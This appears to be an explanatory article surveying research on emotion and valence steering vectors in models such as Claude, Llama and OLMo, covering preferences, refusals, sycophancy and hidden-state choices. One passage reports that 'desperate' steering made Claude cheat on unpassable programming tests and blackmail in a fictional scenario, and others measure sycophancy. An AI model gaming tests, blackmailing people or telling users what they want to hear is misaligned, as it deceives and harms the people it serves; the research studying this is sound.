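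To test whether the vectors affect preferences, the researchers split the activities in half and steered the model only at the words naming the activities in one half. The "blissful" vector raised the scores of the steered activities by 212 points on average, and the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that had won half its comparisons with another activity would win about 77 per cent after the first change and 15 per cent after the second. These are large effects for closely matched activities, but a gain of 212 would still leave the fraud far below formatting tables.

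Across the 35 vectors tested, steering with a vector generally changed preference in line with the earlier correlation between that vector's reading and preference (the two measures correlated at 0.85). Steering with "blissful" and "hostile" had a strong effect only in the middle layers, although their readings predicted preference about equally well in other layers.

Much of this effect could come from a single positive-to-negative axis. Claude's ratings of each emotion's valence correlated at 0.76 with how closely that emotion's vector reading tracked preference. Valence therefore accounts for about 58 per cent of the variation in this tracking across emotions. Vectors for calmer emotions also tended to have higher readings on preferred activities.

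Sofroniew and colleagues also asked Claude to describe the activities during steering. With the "blissful" vector at a strength of 0.3, Claude called the fraud "a delightful and heartwarming activity". At 0.5, Claude left out the fraud and wrote about brightening someone's day. The preference experiment also used 0.5, making the vector half as long as a typical activation. Some of the change in preference may therefore have come from Claude no longer recognising the activity.

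The vectors also affected Claude's behavior. Steering towards "desperate" made Claude cheat more often on programming tests it could not pass honestly and blackmail more often in a fictional scenario, while steering towards "calm" made it do both less often. Valence can't explain the blackmail result, because steering towards "happy" and steering towards "sad" both reduced blackmail. In one example, Claude cheated under "desperate" steering but wrote nothing that sounded desperate.

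### Refusal, agreement and typical words

Sun and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B along the valence and arousal axes they had fitted to its emotion vectors. Lowering arousal made the model refuse more requests, including on tests designed to catch needless refusals, and raising it made the model refuse fewer. Raising arousal also increased sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. They measured this by how often the model's answer to an opinion question matched the opinion the user had just stated. On political questions, the match rate was 78 per cent without steering, 84 per cent with arousal raised and 61 per cent with it lowered.

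Random directions had little effect on either behaviour. Valence affected both, but less consistently. On one set of opinion questions, steering towards either pleasant or unpleasant reduced agreement with the user.

Sun and colleagues propose that steering arousal affects refusals by acting on the words typical of a refusal or a helpful reply, an explanation they call lexical mediation. "I can't" appears in 77 per cent of Llama's refusals and in none of its helpful replies, which often start with "Here". If these words differ in valence and arousal, steering can make the words of one kind of reply more likely without changing how the model assesses the request.

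The mechanism follows from how a model scores words. Leaving aside normalisation, the score of a word is *h*·*u*, where *h* is the final residual stream and *u* is the word's output vector. Adding *αd* to *h* changes the difference between the scores of two words by

*α* *d*·(*u*₁ − *u*₂)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the output vector of "Here" projects to 0.3 on the arousal axis and that of "can't" to −0.2. Steering with *α* = 4 then raises the logit of "Here" relative to that of "can't" by 4 × 0.5 = 2, which multiplies the odds of "Here" against "can't" by about seven.

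The real output vectors give this account uncertain support. Refusing words average −0.011 on valence and −0.007 on arousal, while helpful words average 0.012 on valence and about 0 on arousal. The two groups differ in the expected direction, but by more than three times as much in valence as in arousal. Valence should then be the better control over refusals, but it was less consistent than arousal. Sun and colleagues also report that the line between the two groups lies at 256 degrees, mostly along the arousal axis. Their averages give about 197 degrees, mostly along valence, so at least one of these figures must be wrong or on a different scale.

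On one test, lowering arousal raised the total probability of first words that begin a refusal from 89.6 to 96.8 per cent, as the account predicts, and the refusal rate rose from 86.5 to 93.5 per cent. But other explanations predict this too. For example, if lower arousal made the model treat requests as more dangerous, the score of "can't" would also rise, because the model uses that word to refuse.

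Sun and colleagues therefore recorded the scores of 21 typical words at the start of each reply and froze them at those values for the rest of the reply.

| | Refusals, nothing frozen | Refusals, typical words frozen |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 86.5% | 26.0% |
| Arousal slightly lowered | 90.0% | 44.0% |

Freezing 21 random words changed nothing, so refusals depend on the typical ones. The researchers conclude that the effect of steering also collapses, but the gap between the two rows grows from 3.5 points to 18. The frozen scores came from the start of a steered reply and already included the effect of steering on those words, so the larger gap doesn't refute the account. It does mean that the experiment can't separate a direct effect on the words from an earlier change in how the model processes the request.

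The word-choice account fits sycophancy less well. Sun and colleagues tested that mechanism on refusals, but they measured sycophancy with multiple-choice questions, where a model can agree with the user without using words typical of agreement. The direction of the effect may also depend on the model or the test. In Claude, Sofroniew and colleagues found that steering towards "happy", "loving" or "calm" made replies more sycophantic, although calm is a low-arousal state. Steering away from these emotions made replies harsher. The researchers scored written replies to implausible claims, such as a user's belief that their paintings predict the future, so warmth may have affected the scores more than it would in a multiple-choice test.

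A better test would separate the decision from its usual wording. The model could answer with a code, such as "4" for helping and "7" for refusing, with the meanings swapped at random. If arousal acts only through the words typical of helping or refusing, its effect should disappear. Researchers could also steer only while the model reads the request, so that the added vector can't directly raise the score of any word in the reply. Sun and colleagues steered at every token, including the reply. They acknowledge that steering may also affect attention or planning.

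### Two zones with the same visible text

*Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, by Cameron Berg and Caspar Kaiser, took both precautions in studying a different kind of choice. Berg and Kaiser told models they were visiting two places with meaningless names, such as "Zone K7" and "Zone M2". The model visited each zone six times and wrote a few sentences about its experience each time. It then had to name the zone in which it would continue.

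In the first version of the experiment, the researchers added a valence vector while the model processed and wrote about one randomly chosen zone. Positive steering produced passages about birdsong and lush greenery, and negative steering produced passages about dread and flickering lights. The models tended to choose the zone with the more pleasant passages. This could be ordinary sentiment analysis of their own text, since the preference remained when the models reread the same text without steering.

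The second version removes this difference by keeping the text identical in every condition. The model first writes all its passages without steering. The researchers then run the model over the finished conversation again and add the valence vector only at the tokens from visits to one zone, leaving the other zone and the final question unsteered. The conditions therefore differ only in the model's cache, which stores the keys and values of earlier tokens so that attention heads can read them later.

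They measure preference by the choice margin. If *p*_S is the probability of the steered zone's name and *p*_U that of the other zone's name, the margin is

*m* = ln *p*_S − ln *p*_U

The effect of the hidden steering is the margin with steering minus the margin without it. Subtracting removes any preference that comes from the passages or the names.

In one conversation, OLMo-2-32B had described the steered zone as a cosy room with a crackling fire and the other as something like a laboratory. Without steering, the margin was 1.78, or odds of about 6 to 1 for the cosy zone. Positive steering raised it to 3.53, or about 34 to 1, an effect of 1.75. The model named the cosy zone both times, so a count of choices would not have shown the change.

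Berg and Kaiser found a clear effect in five of seven open models, from the OLMo, Qwen, Mistral and Llama families. The exceptions were Qwen3-32B and Gemma-3-27B. In the other five, more positive steering made the model more likely to choose the steered zone, and more negative steering made it less likely. Random directions of the same length generally had much smaller effects, as did directions for indoor versus outdoor, large versus small and fast versus slow.

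To check whether steering had only made one zone's name more prominent in the model's memory, the researchers asked which zone the model would avoid. The effect reversed in all five models, whereas a more prominent name should have become more likely whichever question they asked. When they combined the two questions, the valence vector had a larger effect than any of 24 random directions in all seven models. In Qwen3-32B the effect came entirely from the question about avoiding, and in Gemma it shrank at the strongest settings.

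In most of the models, steering hardly reduced the ability to repeat the passages word for word, so it had not just corrupted their record of the text. The effect also persisted without any passages, when each visit consisted of only the zone's name and an empty reply. The researchers varied the steering strength more finely in three models and could still detect an effect at one thirty-second of full strength. For OLMo, the steering vector at that strength is about 1 per cent as long as a typical activation, so the result is less likely to depend on pushing the model far outside its normal range.

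They also separated the keys from the values in these three models. Most of the effect came through the values in Qwen3-14B and through the keys in Llama, while both contributed in OLMo. Because keys act only through the attention patterns, an experiment that froze those patterns, like the one on commas in the party stories, would have missed most of the effect in Llama.

No steering is active when the model answers, and the researchers assign the names at random, so the added vector can't act directly on the words of the answer. The same design could test whether arousal affects refusals other than through typical words.

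### The effect of preference training

The developers of OLMo-2-32B released versions from several stages of its training, so Berg and Kaiser could see when the effect appears. The base model was trained only to predict text. The next version was also trained on example replies. The third added direct preference optimisation, which uses pairs of replies and makes the preferred reply in each pair more likely relative to the other. The final version was trained further with reinforcement learning.

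Hidden valence had almost no effect on the base model's choices and a small effect after training on example replies. Most of the increase came with preference training, and the last stage reduced the effect slightly. The valence vectors from the four versions were nearly identical, with cosine similarities above 0.995. Berg and Kaiser conclude that preference training uses a valence representation that the base model already has.

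The effect of the visible text grew in much the same way. The base model hardly favoured a zone even when its passages were clearly more pleasant. It may just be bad at treating the last question as a request to pick the better option, since nobody has trained it to answer requests. If so, training would have improved the model's ability to choose in general, with no special role for hidden states.

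Sofroniew and colleagues found that emotion vectors were already linked to preferences in Claude's base model. Across vectors, the effect of steering correlated with the earlier readings at 0.87, about the same as after training. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the correlation would be high whenever the vectors' effects had the expected order and proportion, even if they were all small. The base model's preferences were in fact weaker than the trained model's. Sofroniew and colleagues also steered at the words naming the options in the question, whereas OLMo had to retrieve the valence from earlier in the conversation.

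### Evaluating an option or representing a state of its own

If positive steering makes a model choose Zone K7, the cache may hold something like "K7 is a good place", which would be close to sentiment, but about a zone instead of a film. Or it may hold something like "I was in a good state in K7", which would be a record of the model's own state.

To test whether the cache held a record of the model's own state, Berg and Kaiser rewrote the visits so that a person called Maya made them, and then asked the model for its own choice. If the cache did hold such a record, steering Maya's visits should affect the choice less than steering the model's own visits. The effects were about the same size, with steering Maya's visits having 1.08 times the effect in OLMo, 1.01 times in Qwen2.5-32B and 0.99 times in Llama. Other wordings of the question gave ratios from 0.64 to 1.22, and no model consistently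 gave more weight to its own visits.

When Maya and the model both visited the zones in one conversation, the model's own visits counted somewhat more, and the ratio fell to 0.88 in OLMo and 0.80 in Qwen2.5. But when the researchers asked which zone Maya would choose, her visits counted more. The models apparently gave extra weight to the visits of whoever was choosing. This is a reasonable way to predict anyone's choice, and it doesn't require a special record of the model's own state.

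Berg and Kaiser also asked the model to predict the choice of Sam, who had never been to either zone. Steering changed the predictions about Sam at least as much as it changed the model's own choice. In the party stories, by contrast, Pythia-2.8b kept two people's attitudes separate. Berg and Kaiser conclude that steering valence mainly changes the value the model assigns to the zone, which affects the answer no matter who is choosing. The Claude results also fit this reading, since steering at the words for an activity changed how Claude described it.

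The best evidence that the model has a state of its own comes from an experiment in which OLMo could remove the steering. The researchers told the model they were applying an "adjustment" to its processing, without explaining what it did, and let it write while steered. They then gave it one tool to apply the adjustment and another to clear it from its next response. In later turns, they steered the model by default and recorded how often it cleared the adjustment.

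| Steering imposed | Turns on which OLMo cleared it |
|---|---|
| Negative, full strength | about 35% |
| Negative, half strength | about 21% |
| Random direction | about 7% |
| Positive | 4–5% |

OLMo showed no similar tendency to choose positive steering. It applied the adjustment at the first opportunity in 13.5 per cent of conversations after exposure to the full positive dose, compared with 10 per cent after exposure without steering. This difference could easily be chance. OLMo also produced denials of having experiences, sometimes in the same reply that cleared the negative steering.

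The steering was active while the model decided whether to use the tool, unlike in the zone experiment, so it could have changed the choice without the model trying to escape a bad state. A negative vector could directly raise the score of words such as "reset", as Sun and colleagues propose for "can't". It could also lead the model to write as though something were wrong, and resetting is a normal response to a fault. Steering with random directions doesn't control for either possibility. Berg and Kaiser acknowledge that the design doesn't separate the effect of the text from that of the hidden state, and they tested only one model. Giving the tools neutral names, and swapping those names between conversations, would test the first possibility.

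On present evidence, the valence vector mostly changes how the model evaluates an option. Berg and Kaiser say it is unknown whether models also have a representation of valence that applies only to themselves. They built their vector from first-person passages about human situations, such as making dumplings or waiting for a scan result, and suggest using situations that only a language model could be in. They also cite *The Pain Axis* (Tagliabue, Dung and Berg, 2026), which describes a pain-related direction in 25 open models that responds to harm aimed at the model rather than at the user. Such a direction would be a better candidate for the model's own state than one that works equally well for someone else, such as Maya.

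Both Berg and Kaiser and Sofroniew and colleagues leave open whether a model feels anything. Sofroniew and colleagues use "functional emotions" to mean patterns of behaviour modelled on those of people under the influence of an emotion, and they set aside the question of subjective experience. Berg and Kaiser argue that probably no behavioural result could establish experience. They add that the behaviour's origin in training doesn't count against experience either, because animals also learn through reward which states to seek and which to escape.
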